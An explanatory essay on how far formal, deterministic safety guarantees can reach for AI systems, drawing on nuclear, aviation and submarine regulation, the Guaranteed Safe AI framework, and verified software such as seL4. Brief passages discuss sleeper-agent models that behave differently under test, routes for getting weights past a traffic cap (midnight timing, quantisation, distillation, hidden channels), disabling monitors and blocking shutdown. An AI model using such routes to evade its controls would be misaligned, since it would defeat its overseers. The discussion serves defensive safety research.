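# Verifiable and provably safe AI components: how far hard guarantees against severe risks can reach

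## What is a deterministic guarantee, and why ask for one against the worst harms?

A deterministic guarantee shows that a specified failure cannot occur as long as a stated set of assumptions holds. It differs from an estimate of how often the failure occurs. For decades, nuclear regulators, aviation authorities and the US Navy have demanded something like this for a few accidents they consider intolerable, such as a reactor core melting after a pipe breaks or a submarine flooding and being unable to surface. Some AI safety researchers want the same for the worst harms that AI systems might cause. Whether they can have it depends heavily on which part of an AI system the guarantee covers, because people wrote some parts line by line, while training produced others.

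### The terms

The trained part is a neural network, a long chain of simple arithmetic operations that turns input numbers into output numbers. These operations use adjustable numbers called weights. Training repeatedly adjusts the weights until the network's outputs on example data are close to the desired ones. A language model is a very large neural network trained on text. It computes how likely each possible word or word fragment is to come next in a passage, and it writes by picking one, adding it to the passage and repeating. An AI agent is a language model connected to ordinary software that acts on what the model writes, so its output can run a program, send a message or pay a bill.

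The makers of a language model choose its arithmetic and training data, but not its individual weights. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025), a paper from the AI risk organisation SaferAI, describes such models as "grown" because their internal structure comes from fitting free variables to data, and developers have no first-principles blueprint of the result. An opaque learned model is a network of this kind. Its behaviour comes from training, and its makers cannot fully explain its internal workings.

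A specification is a precise mathematical statement of what a system must or must not do. For example, the software in a hospital infusion pump might receive a requested rate *x* and be required never to command more than 10 millilitres an hour. If the programmer wrote the output as min(*x*, 10), the proof has two cases. If *x* is at most 10, the output is *x*, which is within the limit; if *x* is larger, the output is 10. These cases cover every possible number, including those no tester would think to try. Proofs about real software have far more steps than a person can reliably follow, so engineers write them in a formal language and use a program called a proof checker to confirm that each step follows from earlier ones by a permitted rule. Formal verification means proving in this machine-checked way that a system meets its specification. A verifier is sound if it never reports a false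 property as proved. It may still fail to prove a true one, for instance by running out of time, but engineers accept this because it doesn't lead them to trust an unsafe system.

The pump proof assumes that the motor delivers the rate the software commands, that the compiler translated the program correctly into machine instructions, that the proof checker has no bug, and that 10 was the right limit for the patient. These assumptions make up the trusted base, which is everything that the proof does not check but that must be right for it to hold in practice. Failures of proved systems have tended to come from this base. The proof was also easy because the cap was a visible line in the program. An opaque learned model, such as a neural network, may in fact never exceed some limit, but it has no line that anyone can point to as the reason.

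### Two ways of analysing safety

Safety engineers distinguish two kinds of analysis, which Touzet and colleagues explain for readers in AI. Deterministic safety analysis selects a limited number of severe but credible accidents in advance, assumes they happen under unfavourable conditions, and checks the system's response against fixed limits. Nuclear engineers call these "design basis accidents". The result is pass or fail and does not depend on how likely the accident is. Probabilistic safety analysis tries to list every plausible accident, which can mean thousands of sequences for a complex plant, and estimates the frequency and severity of each using realistic figures instead of pessimistic ones. It produces a risk profile, such as the annual probability of a core meltdown.

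Reactor fuel keeps producing heat after the chain reaction stops, so a reactor that loses its cooling water can destroy its own core. The US Code of Federal Regulations' *Acceptance criteria for emergency core cooling systems for light-water nuclear power reactors* therefore require the owner to calculate how the emergency cooling would perform after pipe breaks of many sizes and locations, up to a complete break of the largest pipe in the coolant system, with both ends open. The calculated temperature of the cladding, the metal tube around the fuel, must stay at or below 2,200 °F (about 1,200 °C). Oxidation may not consume more than 17 per cent of the cladding's thickness at any point, and the hydrogen released may not exceed 1 per cent of what would form if all the cladding around the fuel reacted. The core must also keep a shape that water can cool, and the cooling must last for as long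 as the radioactivity requires. Touzet and colleagues explain that the analyst also assumes the worst single failure of a safety system at the same time as the pipe break.

Under this rule, the owner must analyze such a break as if it were certain to happen, and gets no relief for showing that it is unlikely. But the rule allows for the calculation being wrong. An owner who uses a realistic computer model of the accident must account for the model's uncertainties, so that there is a "high level of probability" that the limits hold. An owner who discovers an error that shifts the calculated peak temperature by more than 50 °F must report it within 30 days.

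A classic example from aviation is an engine that fails at the worst moment of take-off. *Climb* in the US Code of Federal Regulations requires an airliner with its most critical engine dead and its landing gear up to climb at a gradient of at least 2.4 per cent if it has two engines (24 metres of height for every kilometre flown), 2.7 per cent if it has three and 3.0 per cent if it has four. This requirement applies however rarely engines fail. The Federal Aviation Administration's *System Design and Analysis* (2024) states the general principle that designers must assume the failure of any single element during any one flight, "regardless of its probability", and that the failure must not be catastrophic.

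In 1982, as aircraft acquired more safety-critical systems that interacted with one another, the FAA began assigning statistical probabilities to failures to supplement engineering judgment. Under the current rule, which the agency published as *System Safety Assessments* (2024), a catastrophic failure condition must be extremely improbable, meaning that no one expects it during the entire operational life of all aircraft of the type. It also must not result from a single failure. A manufacturer must meet both requirements, so even a part with an excellent reliability record cannot be the only safeguard against a crash.

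SUBSAFE, the US Navy's certification programme for submarines, leans furthest towards the deterministic side. *Statement of Rear Admiral Paul E. Sullivan* (Sullivan, 2003) gives its history. In April 1963 the USS *Thresher* sank on a deep test dive with 129 people aboard. The boat had about 3,000 silver-brazed pipe joints exposed to full sea pressure. Inspectors had tested 145 of them with ultrasound during its last shipyard stay and found 14 per cent substandard, which would imply more than 400 bad joints on the boat. The Navy believes that at least one gave way, and it created SUBSAFE within two months of the sinking. The programme covers only the watertightness of the hull and the boat's ability to recover from flooding. Certification requires "objective quality evidence", such as weld records, test forms and signatures, and the Navy does not certify without it, however good the work was.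 Touzet and colleagues add that the Navy keeps probabilistic estimates out of certification because nobody can verify them, but uses them selectively for risks from new technology, such as fires in lithium-ion batteries.

The US Navy lost sixteen submarines to non-combat causes between 1915 and 1963. In the following forty years, according to Sullivan, it lost only the *Scorpion*, which did not have SUBSAFE certification. That record is striking, but a before-and-after count cannot separate the effect of certification from other improvements in submarine building over the same decades. The program also needed upkeep, as reviews in the mid-1980s found complacency and people who had started to treat requirements as goals. SUBSAFE also provides documented compliance, which is weaker than a mathematical proof, and the Navy describes its aim as "maximum reasonable assurance".

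### The argument for AI

Touzet and colleagues surveyed these three sectors together with finance and cybersecurity, and found that all five mix deterministic and probabilistic elements. In finance, supervisors make banks show that they would survive fixed scenarios such as a severe recession. In cybersecurity, analysts score a known vulnerability by its severity and largely set aside how likely an attack is. These last two are weak examples of guarantees, because a bank stress test guarantees little outside its own scenario and a severity score guarantees nothing. The survey supports the claim that all five industries have some requirements that apply regardless of how likely the harm is, but it gives much less support to the idea that all of them have proofs.

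The SaferAI paper goes further than its survey, arguing that some AI harms are so severe that their probability must be zero, and that regulators should require deterministic safety proofs for them. This position rests more on a value judgment about severity than on precedent. Aviation rules, for example, require catastrophic failures to be extremely improbable and to have no single cause, but they don't require zero probability. A reader who thinks "zero" is too strong can still accept the weaker conclusion that the worst harms call for evidence other than failure rates.

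According to the paper, current AI systems cannot supply a deterministic guarantee. Deterministic analysis depends on a fixed list of accidents, and nobody can draw one up for these systems. General-purpose models work in countless domains, develop abilities their makers did not foresee and remain poorly understood, so any list of credible accidents would be incomplete and would keep changing. Unlike a coolant pipe, a model can also find ways around safety rules, for example by following the letter of an instruction while defeating its purpose, so even a well-defined boundary may not hold. Finally, some of the worst outcomes, such as loss of human control over an AI system, cannot be tested directly, and nobody knows well which observable signs would show that they are near.

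These are good reasons against listing accidents, but a proof doesn't need such a list. The pump proof specifies one forbidden output and shows that no input can produce it, whether the input is random or cleverly chosen. The paper recommends two lines of research based on roughly the same hope. One is "guaranteed safe AI", which combines a model of the world, a specification and a verifier. The other is interpretability work that might make existing networks transparent enough to check. Both depend on someone being able to write down the forbidden outcome.

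### Why more testing does not close the gap

An obvious alternative is to test the system so heavily that the remaining doubt becomes negligible. The arithmetic is simple. Suppose that a system fails with probability *p* on each trial, independently of the others. The chance that *n* trials all come out clean is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The highest failure rate that *n* clean trials leave open at 95 per cent confidence is the *p* for which this chance equals 0.05. Taking logarithms gives

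*n* · ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3.0,

and since ln(1 − *p*) is very close to −*p* when *p* is small, *p* ≈ 3/*n*. Three hundred clean trials show that the failure rate is probably below 1 per cent. A bound of one in a billion takes about three billion clean trials, and a single failure among them lifts the bound to about 4.7 in three billion.

One in a billion is a real target in aviation. European rules for vertical take-off aircraft apply that rate per flight hour to catastrophic failures in their "enhanced" category, while minor failures may occur once in a thousand flight hours, according to the International Federation of Airworthiness. Three billion flight hours is about 340,000 years, so engineers calculate the rate instead of establishing it by flying. They use the measured failure rates of parts and the independence of redundant ones. For example, if three independent systems each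 fail once in a thousand hours, the chance that all three fail in the same hour is one in a billion.

That shortcut mostly doesn't work for AI, because three copies of one language model, or three models trained on much the same text, are likely to fail on the same input. The FAA counts a set of failures as a single failure unless the applicant can show that they are independent, so failures of the three copies would count as one. Touzet and colleagues see a similar weakness in attempts to quantify the safety of AI systems, which often multiply confidence figures as though the arguments behind them were independent.

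Running enough trials is less of an obstacle for software than for aircraft. Ten thousand copies of a model, each answering one question a second, would complete three billion trials in three and a half days. If each trial were an hour of work by an agent, the same copies would need 34 years. Meeting the formula's assumptions is harder. The trials must reflect the conditions of actual use, and an attacker changes those conditions. An input that occurs once in a trillion ordinary requests will probably never appear in the test, yet someone who discovers it can send it every time. The system must also stay the same, so the count must restart after each retraining. Finally, someone must be able to recognise a failure, which may not be possible for harms that leave no clear sign.

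Testing also requires the system to behave the same way in the test as in use. *Containment Verification* (Moon and Varshney, 2026) cites experiments on "sleeper agents", models with a hidden bad behaviour that survived standard safety training because the models could tell training from deployment. Three billion clean trials of such a model would be evidence only of how it behaves under test.

### Empirical, distributional and universal guarantees

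The difference between testing and proof fits into an ordering that Moon and Varshney propose. They rank a guarantee γ by S(γ), the set of adversarial situations about which it makes a claim. An empirical guarantee covers the inputs that someone tested. A distributional guarantee covers inputs drawn from an assumed distribution, and the 3/*n* bound belongs here, since it holds for inputs that resemble the test inputs and only as an average over them. A universal guarantee covers every case in a defined set. In their notation,

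S(empirical) ⊆ S(distributional) ⊆ S(universal).

They place red teaming (deliberately trying to make a model misbehave), interpretability, and monitoring of a model's written reasoning at the empirical level. They say training from human ratings or written principles reaches the distributional level when its assumptions hold, which seems generous because such training comes with no calculated bound on failures. They reserve the universal level for proofs about the software that stands between an agent and the outside world, and hold that no method that acts on the model itself can reach it. This looks right for today's language models but is too strong as a general claim, since verifiers can prove some properties of small networks for every input in a region.

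A universal guarantee also covers only a set that somebody has defined. In Moon and Varshney's own work, that set contains every action the software's interface can express, which is enough to rule out, say, a payment above a limit. The guarantee does not cover whether a message the agent is allowed to send is a lie. For someone worried about deception, a distributional estimate of how often a model deceives people may be more useful, even though it is weaker in form.

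### Zero for which accidents?

People choose which accidents and assumptions a deterministic guarantee covers, so a critic can fairly say that "zero" holds only for what they chose. There are examples from nuclear power, aviation and submarines. The 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island reactor was a cascade of equipment failures and human errors of a kind that deterministic analysis had struggled to predict, according to Touzet and colleagues. When the FAA revised its rules in 2024, it conceded that the existing ones did not prevent it from certifying an aircraft in which an undetected failure, combined with one further failure, could cause a catastrophe. SUBSAFE does not cover fire, weapons or reactor safety, which fall under other programmes, and when submarines acquired computerised steering, the US Navy set up a separate certification for it in 2004.

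Likelihood also affects which accidents are on the list, since an accident must be "credible" to be included. In *Risk-Informed Changes to Loss-of-Coolant Accident Technical Requirements* (2005), the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission proposed letting reactor owners choose a risk-informed alternative to the standard analysis of coolant loss. The requirements in force in July 2026 still cover breaks in pipes up to the largest. If the proposal had been adopted, "the plant survives every design basis accident" would have meant something different.

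The industries handle this by running both analyses. After Three Mile Island, nuclear regulators gave much more weight to probabilistic studies, in which analysts search for combinations of failures that nobody had listed and trace them from core damage through the failure of the containment building to the effects on people outside. The regulators kept the deterministic requirements as a minimum that applies even if those estimates are wrong.

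A line of probability theory shows how the two fit together. Let *H* be the harm that a specification forbids, and let *A* stand for the condition that every assumption of the proof holds. Then

P(*H*) = P(*H* | *A*) · P(*A*) + P(*H* | not *A*) · P(not *A*).

A correct proof makes the first term zero, so P(*H*) can be no larger than P(not *A*), the probability that some assumption fails. This is the useful sense in which a proof can deliver "zero". For an AI agent inside verified software, P(not *A*) depends on compilers, operating systems, hardware and the completeness of the interface. Engineers have long experience with those, and hardly any with the inner workings of a network trained on data.

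The estimate is harder than its nuclear counterpart in one respect, because a capable agent that meets a barrier may search for the weakest assumption, whereas a pipe breaks at random. Past failure rates of the operating system could therefore badly understate P(not *A*). The inequality also covers only the harm written into the specification. The proof gives no bound on any other harm, which has to be assessed by probabilistic analysis alone.

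## Which severe harms can be stated precisely enough for a proof?

The feared harms from AI range from stolen model weights to people losing control over their own institutions, and some are far easier to write into a specification than others. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, a position paper (Dalrymple, Skalse et al., 2024), describes what a guarantee against such harms would need.

### World model, specification and verifier

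Their framework has three parts. The world model describes mathematically how the AI system's actions affect its surroundings. The safety specification states, in the terms of that model, which effects are acceptable. The verifier proves that the system meets the specification in the world the model describes, or bounds the probability that it does. Nobody has to understand the AI system, since the verifier can check its outputs before they take effect.

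The verifier needs a world model because most harms happen outside the computer. It can prove that the infusion pump's software enforces the cap without any data about patients, but to prove that no patient comes to harm, it needs a description of what the drug does to the body.

In the paper's formal version, the AI system is a policy π, a rule that gives the probability of each next action from everything the system has observed and done so far. The world model *m* takes a state of the world and an action and returns a set of probability distributions over what happens next. A single distribution can express a known probability, such as that of a valve sticking one time in a thousand. The set allows for unknown probabilities. If engineers have no idea how an operator will respond to an alarm, the model can include every response they think possible without assigning probabilities, and the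 verifier must then show that the specification holds for all of them. The specification ψ assigns a number between 0 and 1 to each pair (π, *m*), and the verifier calculates or bounds that number. The system passes if the result lies in a permitted range.

The number can be a probability of harm, which requires a definition of harm. An appendix to the paper defines it by comparison. Each outcome has a utility from 0 to 1, and the context determines a default, the utility one would normally expect. An action causes harm if its outcome is worse than the default and some other action would have led to a better outcome. Suppose an AI system recommends a drug that leads to an outcome with utility 0.3, when another drug would have led to 0.8. The recommendation caused harm if the default is 0.6 but not if it is 0.2, although it was a poor choice in both cases.

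Taking inaction as the default gives a natural specification for severe risks, namely that the system must not make a catastrophe *H* appreciably more likely than it would be if the system did nothing. If *j* stands for any of the descriptions of the world that the model allows, the requirement is

P*ⱼ*(*H* | system acts) ≤ P*ⱼ*(*H* | system does nothing) + ε, for every *j*.

If a region has a 2 per cent chance of a major blackout in a year with the system idle, and the allowed increase, ε, is 0.1 percentage points, the verifier must show that the chance is at most 2.1 per cent with the system running, but not that blackouts are impossible. An idle system can be a poor baseline, though. An autopilot that does nothing in mid-flight will probably crash the aircraft, so nearly any behaviour would pass by comparison. The existing crew would be a better baseline. Dalrymple and colleagues present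 their definition of harm only as a starting point and expect it to be very difficult to apply to a complex world model.

They also grade world models by how much safety each would give if it worked. At the bottom there is no model, and the assumptions about the world stay implicit in the training data. Above that come trained simulators that nobody can inspect, then causal models that experts have audited, then models proved to be valid simplifications of physical law. At the top there is again no model, because the specification holds in every possible world. For some properties, this top level is the easiest to reach. The pump's cap, for example, holds whatever the patient or the weather is like.

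### Three kinds of property

A good way to sort harms is by how much of the world a specification has to describe. A boundary property concerns actions that cross a defined interface, and software can check it without judging what a text means. For example, "No payment above $500 leaves without a signed approval" needs almost no world model. A property of physical state concerns a measurable quantity, such as the voltage on a power line, so it needs a model of how commands change that quantity. A property of meaning or long-run consequence concerns what a text leads people to believe, or what an action causes over months through other people's choices. It needs a model of minds and societies, and often a definition that people dispute.

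The table sorts eight harms this way. For the last three, the exact version is a boundary property, a proxy that covers only a small part of the harm.

| Harm | Kind of property | Exact version that a proof could cover | What that version leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copying out model weights | Boundary | Outgoing traffic stays under a daily cap | Slow leaks and other routes |
| Unauthorised payments | Boundary | Every payment carries a valid approval for that amount and payee | Approvals won by fraud |
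| Destroying files | Boundary | No command that deletes or overwrites reaches protected folders | Damage to files outside them |
| Tampering with monitoring | Boundary | The agent cannot write to the logs or to the monitor's code | Bad behaviour that the monitor records but misjudges |
| Unsafe grid commands | Physical state | Voltages and line loads stay within limits after every command | Faults that the grid model omits |
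| Dangerous biological advice | Meaning or consequence | A DNA synthesiser refuses every sequence on a fixed list | Unlisted sequences, and all advice in words |
| Deception | Meaning or consequence | Every figure in a report matches a named database | A misleading choice of true figures |
| Loss of human control | Meaning or consequence | The agent cannot block the shutdown signal | People who no longer dare to send it |

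Payments are easy to specify because the bank's software must already represent the amount, the payee and the approval formally in order to make a payment. Harmful advice has no comparable representation, because whether advice does harm depends on many facts about the person who receives it, as Dalrymple and colleagues point out. One could instead require that a chatbot never give advice it believes to be harmful, but checking this would need a reliable way of reading beliefs out of an opaque model. Under Goodhart's law, a measurable stand-in for harm also tends to stop tracking what people care about once something optimises for it, so a stand-in that works for ordinary software may fail with a system that is good at planning.

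### A worked example: capping outgoing traffic

Suppose that a developer keeps 1 terabyte of weights in a data centre with a single gateway to the outside, and that the gateway's software stops sending once 10 gigabytes have left on any calendar day. Let *b*(*d*) be the number of bytes sent on day *d*. The specification is

*b*(*d*) ≤ 10¹⁰, for every day *d* in every possible run of the system.

"Every possible run" includes those in which the AI system tries as hard as it can to get the weights out. Over *k* days at most *k* · 10¹⁰ bytes can leave. The weights take up 10¹² bytes, so stealing them would use up at least 100 days' allowance. This assumes the weights are incompressible, which means that no shorter message would let the recipient rebuild them. The argument doesn't depend on the AI system's abilities or aims, and the gateway needs only a counter and a clock. The cap also leaves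 room for useful work, since 10 gigabytes a day is enough for two million text replies of 5 kilobytes each.

Even this specification involves a choice about how to apply the limit. Because the count resets at midnight, a thief could send the first 10 gigabytes just before midnight at the end of day 1 and the last 10 just after midnight at the start of day 100, finishing in a little over 98 days. If the rate were instead limited to about 116 kilobytes a second at every moment, which allows the same daily total, the theft would take the full 100 days.

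A bigger gap is that a thief can compress real weights. Rounding each weight from 16 bits to 4 shrinks the file to 250 gigabytes, often with little loss of ability, and sending that takes 25 days. A recipient who already has a closely related model needs only the differences. Someone could also train an imitation on the model's ordinary answers without moving any weights. The byte count excludes data carried out of the building on a hard drive, sent over an unlisted connection, or hidden in the timing of messages. The proof also doesn't protect small secrets such as a 32-byte encryption key, which can leave in an instant. It provides a delay on one route, which helps only if someone notices the transfer within those weeks and can stop it.

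### Can anyone model the world well enough?

A guarantee about properties beyond the interface is only as good as the world model it relies on. Andrew Dickson argues in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024) that proofs are about symbols, and that physics, chemistry and biology have no complete set of symbolic rules. For the Mars rover *Perseverance*, for example, engineers used a verification tool to show that bugs would not make the landing software fail, but they proved nothing about the landing itself. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and one analysis Dickson cites attributes roughly 20 per cent of the failure risk to software, so perfect software would leave the other 80 per cent. He adds that self-driving cars come with no proof that they will not crash, despite large investments and a strong commercial reason to make them safe.

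Nora Ammann, who co-wrote the framework, answers that a model has to be correct but doesn't have to be exact. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* gives the example of a model that predicts only that a temperature will stay below 50 degrees. Such a model is conservative if it allows every outcome that can really happen, even if it also allows many that can't.

Conservative models also weaken Dickson's objection about initial conditions, because a proof can work from a range of possible starting states. Dickson doubts that anyone can measure the starting state of a complex system well enough, and points to a multi-year effort at Google that mapped one-millionth of a human brain and produced 1.4 petabytes of data. To see how a range can be enough, suppose that a tank must stay below 50 degrees, its thermometer is accurate to within 2 degrees, and its heater can raise the temperature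 by at most 1 degree a minute. If the thermometer reads 40, the true temperature is at most 42, so the tank is safe for just under eight minutes whatever the heater does. Engineers have built models of this kind for aircraft controllers and parts of self-driving cars, and power grids are a plausible next case because their physics is well known.

This approach fails for people. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest representing a person by the set of everything that person might do. A realistic set includes being persuaded, misled or provoked by almost any message, so the verifier cannot approve any message. A commenter on Ammann's post asked how anybody would build a conservative model of human psychology, or specify that an AI system will not exploit it. Ammann had already conceded much of this in the post, where she writes that the approach does not suit chatbots or problems that depend on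 what individuals do. She also conceded the point about chatbots in an interview for The Cognitive Revolution's *Guaranteed Safe AI?*.

The sharpest disagreement is about biology, partly because the framework paper makes two different claims. The first is that a DNA synthesiser could provably refuse to make certain pathogens, and the second, broader claim is that an AI system could verify, for any given sequence, that the risk of harmful use stays below a bound. Dickson disputes the second claim, arguing that predicting what a new virus does to a person would require simulating the whole body, with its 36 trillion cells, over years. In 2022 the leading simulation covered one very simple cell for 20 minutes. Zac Hatfield-Dodds, in the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, says that such proposals would require something like a thousand years of progress in microbiology.

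Ammann replies with a narrower question, whether a virus can get into a human cell. She proposes modelling each protein the virus encodes against each protein on the surface of human cells, within a patch of membrane 100 nanometres in radius, and clearing the virus only if no pair allows entry. This rule would also block some useful gene therapies. The narrower question is much simpler, but answering it still requires reliable bounds on how proteins interact, and Ammann accepts that her wider plan is too hard for current capabilities. It also covers only viral infection, and Dickson notes that a sequence can do harm in other ways. His argument does not apply to a synthesiser that checks orders against a fixed list, because comparing strings of letters requires no knowledge of biology, but such a check misses any harmful sequence that is not on the list.

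Dickson also thinks the framework's supporters are promising failure rates of zero. Agustin Martinez Suñe, commenting on the post, objects that the specification can involve probabilities of harm. The paper's definition supports this objection because it allows a bound on a probability as well as a strict proof.

The bound can also allow for errors in the world model. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a policy proved safe for *n* steps will be safe in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)*ⁿ*. For a system that acts once a second, an ε of one in a million gives a bound of about 92 per cent for a day and less than 8 per cent for thirty days. Short approvals that need renewal therefore make sense, and the framework recommends them. Finding ε is harder. Engineers can estimate it for a pump from long records, but a new technology has no such records, and an AI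 system that searches for the model's mistakes raises ε.

Monitoring during operation offers some protection against a wrong model. A monitor compares the model's predictions with sensor readings and hands control to a simpler backup when they diverge. This is useful even with a guarantee, because the guarantee depends on assumptions and a monitor can detect when some of them fail. A critic in the comments on Ammann's post, who likes the idea, therefore goes too far in thinking it would be pointless for anyone who really believed they had a guarantee. However, the monitor has to detect the failure before the damage is done. It may have time to do so when a transformer is overheating, but detecting that a secret has leaked does not make it secret again.

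A proof about a machine also doesn't show that the physical machine in use is the one the proof describes. Dickson thinks only intensive and continuous physical inspection could settle this, while Ammann proposes cryptographic authentication and tamper-resistant hardware. Either way, the match between the machine and the proof is part of the trusted base. This problem also affects boundary properties, because a customer who uses a model over the internet cannot see which software is running on the server.

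Dickson concludes that strong guarantees will be out of reach for "most or all of the AI threats of greatest concern". That seems right for deception, open-ended biological advice and loss of human control taken as a whole, but wrong for theft of weights, unauthorised payments, destruction of files and tampering with monitors, where a useful specification needs almost no model of the world. Unsafe grid commands fall in between, and whether strong guarantees are possible for them depends on how well engineers can bound the behaviour of the equipment and the people who use it.

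Loss of control can be partly specified for a proof, because many loss-of-control scenarios involve actions the AI takes through an interface, such as copying weights or disabling a monitor. Blocking those actions makes the scenarios harder to carry out, but nobody can show that the list of actions is complete.

Another way to limit deception, without having to define it, is to leave the system almost no choice in what it outputs. Ammann suggests accepting an answer only if it comes with a proof that it is the only correct one. The system can then only give that answer or decline, a choice that conveys at most one bit, so it cannot hide a message in its wording or design. Few valuable tasks have exactly one correct answer, however. She also allows a looser version that caps how much information the choice of answer can carry, but each extra bit gives the system more room to hide a message.

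### From intent to specification

Even for a boundary property, someone has to translate what they intend into a formula. *Evaluating LLM-driven User-Intent Formalization for Verification-Aware Languages* (Lahiri, 2024) explains that no algorithm can guarantee that the formula matches the intent, because the intent exists only in informal language. *Intent Formalization* (Lahiri, 2026) gives the example of a request to remove duplicates from the list 1, 2, 3, 2, 4, which could mean returning either 1, 2, 3, 4 or 1, 3, 4. A program can satisfy one reading and still be wrong for a user who meant the other.

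A specification can fail by rejecting correct behaviour or by accepting wrong behaviour. Lahiri tests for both with examples. The specification should accept each known correct output and reject an altered version of it. In one case, GPT-4 wrote a specification for a program that finds the elements two lists share. It required every element of the result to appear in both lists and no element to appear twice. Expert reviewers rated it strong, but an empty list always satisfies it, because it doesn't require every shared element to appear in the result.

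Safety specifications can have gaps of the same sort. An agent can obey the rule "Every delete command needs approval" and still destroy a file without approval by overwriting it with zeros. Altering outputs to test a specification reveals such a gap only if someone thinks of the right alteration. Lahiri wants alterations that resemble the natural mistakes of people and AI systems. That standard is sensible for ordinary bugs, but if a system searches for loopholes, the tester also needs alterations that don't resemble natural mistakes.

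Asking people about concrete cases helps. Lahiri and colleagues' tool TiCoder generates several candidate programs from a request, finds inputs on which they disagree, and asks the user which result is right. In a study with 15 professional developers, the share of AI-written code that they judged correctly rose from 40 to 84 per cent. The study was small and used benchmark problems with a right answer. Dalrymple and colleagues propose a similar method for safety, in which AI systems generate cases where two candidate specifications differ. This could work well for a payment rule but is less promising for loss of control, because people looking at the same case may disagree about whether anyone has lost control.

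Such disagreements raise the question of who decides what risk is acceptable. Dalrymple and colleagues want the criteria to come from collective deliberation, ideally, and they argue that an explicit specification makes this easier because regulators and outsiders can read it and object. Public authorities already make these decisions for reactors and airliners. The choices are not technical, because they determine who is exposed to harm. A strict rule for DNA synthesis deprives patients of therapies that would have helped them, while a lax one puts everyone whom an outbreak could reach at risk. Verification can show whether a system meets either rule, but not which rule to adopt. If a developer writes its own specification and also picks ε, it can set the limit at whatever its product already achieves and truthfully announce a proof. Outsiders can object to that only if they see the specification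 and the assumptions along with the proof.

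## What does it take to prove ordinary software correct, and do the proofs hold up?

Formal verification has been used longest on ordinary software, because people wrote every line and each instruction has a defined meaning. The infusion pump's cap needed one comparison and a proof with two cases. Most programs are harder to verify because they run for years, store information about past events and respond to new ones in any order. A proof must cover runs of every length.

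### Invariants

Engineers do this with an invariant, a statement about the program's memory that is true at the start and stays true after every step. Suppose that a gateway may send at most ten messages a day, and that its program for one day is

```
count = 0
repeat:
    wait for a message
    if count < 10:
        count = count + 1
        send the message
```

The invariant is count ≤ 10. It holds at the start, when count is 0. Suppose it holds when a message arrives. If count is 10, the test fails and nothing changes. If count is lower, it is at most 9, so it is at most 10 after the addition. The invariant therefore holds after any number of messages.

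Finding the right invariant is often the hard part. Suppose each message uses two units of the allowance, and the program checks that count ≠ 10 before adding 2. The counter still never exceeds 10, because it goes 0, 2, 4, 6, 8, 10 and stops. But the invariant count ≤ 10 is no longer enough to prove this, because a count of 9 satisfies it, passes the check and becomes 11. The proof needs a stronger invariant, that count is even and at most 10, which rules out 9.

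Concurrency makes this much harder. If two processors run the original loop on a shared counter, both may find it at 9, pass the loop's check and add 1, which gives 11. Testing rarely reveals this error, because both processors must reach the check at almost the same instant. The usual fix is a lock that only one processor can hold at a time. The invariant must then also state which processor may change the counter and when.

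### Refinement

For a large program, engineers usually prove safety first for a short abstract model and then show that the real program follows it. An abstract model of the gateway might keep the set of messages sent that day and allow another only while the set has fewer than ten members. The program keeps no such set, only a number. Engineers link the two with a relation *R*, which here requires count to equal the size of the set. They then prove that the starting states are related, and that the model can match every step of the program. If *a* is a state of the model and *c* a state of the program, the second condition is

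if *R*(*a*, *c*) and *c* → *c*′, then there is an *a*′ with *a* →\* *a*′ and *R*(*a*′, *c*′),

where →\* means zero or more steps. Every run of the program then corresponds to a run of the model. If the model can never send an eleventh message, neither can the program. This is called refinement.

Refinement preserves limits on what happens in a single run, but not secrecy, which depends on comparing runs. For example, a model that may answer 0 or 1 at random reveals nothing, but a program that follows this model by always answering with one bit of a password leaks that bit. This kind of refinement also doesn't show that the program ever does anything useful, since a program that never sends a message also follows the model.

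### The landmark proofs

The best-known example is the kernel seL4. A kernel is the part of an operating system that has full control of the hardware and keeps other programs apart. Fisher, Launchbury and Richards (2017) report in *The HACMS program* that seL4 has about 10,000 lines of C and that its proof took about 480,000 lines in the proof assistant Isabelle/HOL. Design and programming took two person-years, the proof another eleven, and the tools nine more. The seL4 team proved that the kernel meets its specification and enforces access rights and, separately, that it can prevent information from flowing between programs. They also proved that the compiled machine code has the same meaning as the C, so the guarantees don't depend on the compiler being correct.

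CompCert is a compiler for the subset of C that the aviation industry uses, with a proof that the machine code it produces behaves as the source program does. The code and proof total 42,000 lines and took three person-years. Fisher and colleagues suggest that it needed less work than seL4 because correctness is easy to state for a compiler but very hard to state for a kernel, and because a compiler works in separate passes that engineers can verify one at a time. Programs compiled with CompCert ran 12 per cent slower than those compiled with the standard compiler GCC at its usual optimisation level. seL4 took 227 processor cycles to pass a message, compared with 206 for an unverified rival. Labour was therefore a bigger obstacle than speed, especially as a 2006 study had estimated that there were fewer than 5,000 formal-methods experts in the world.

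The US defence research agency DARPA tested such software against attackers in a programme called HACMS. Professional penetration testers first had six weeks with a commercial quadcopter and its source code, and they took control of it in flight. Researchers then replaced most of its software, writing much of it in a language that rules out memory errors. They proved that the new system was memory-safe, that it discarded every message that was malformed or lacked valid credentials, and that every valid message reaching the aircraft would eventually take effect. The testers had another six weeks, again with the source code, and failed to break in over the radio link.

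In the second phase, the mission computer ran seL4 with the critical software in one partition and an ordinary Linux system with a camera application in another. The testers received administrator rights inside the Linux partition. They destroyed the camera application during a flight but could not get out of the partition or disturb the flight controls. They had no more success with an optionally piloted Boeing helicopter modified in the same way.

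The verified software withstood skilled attackers in these tests, but testing cannot rule out every attack. DARPA excluded physical attacks and assumed that the hardware was correct. The quadcopter's original software also had no security, so the first phase cannot separate the effect of the proofs from that of a careful rewrite. The second phase is better evidence for the proofs, because the attackers started inside the machine and had to get past the kernel's separation.

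### How well AI writes verified code

AI systems have greatly reduced this labour, though how much depends on the language. In Dafny and Verus, the programmer adds hints such as invariants, and an automatic solver tries to complete the proof. In Lean and Rocq (formerly called Coq), the proof consists of explicit steps, and a small program called the kernel checks them.

The baseline is *A benchmark for vericoding*, in which Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues (2025) gave language models formal specifications and asked for a program together with its proof. The models usually had five attempts and saw the verifier's error messages between attempts. The headline success rates were 82 per cent in Dafny, 44 in Verus and 27 in Lean, with a task counted as solved if any of nine models solved it. The best single model in each language did considerably worse. Most tasks had solutions of under 100 lines.

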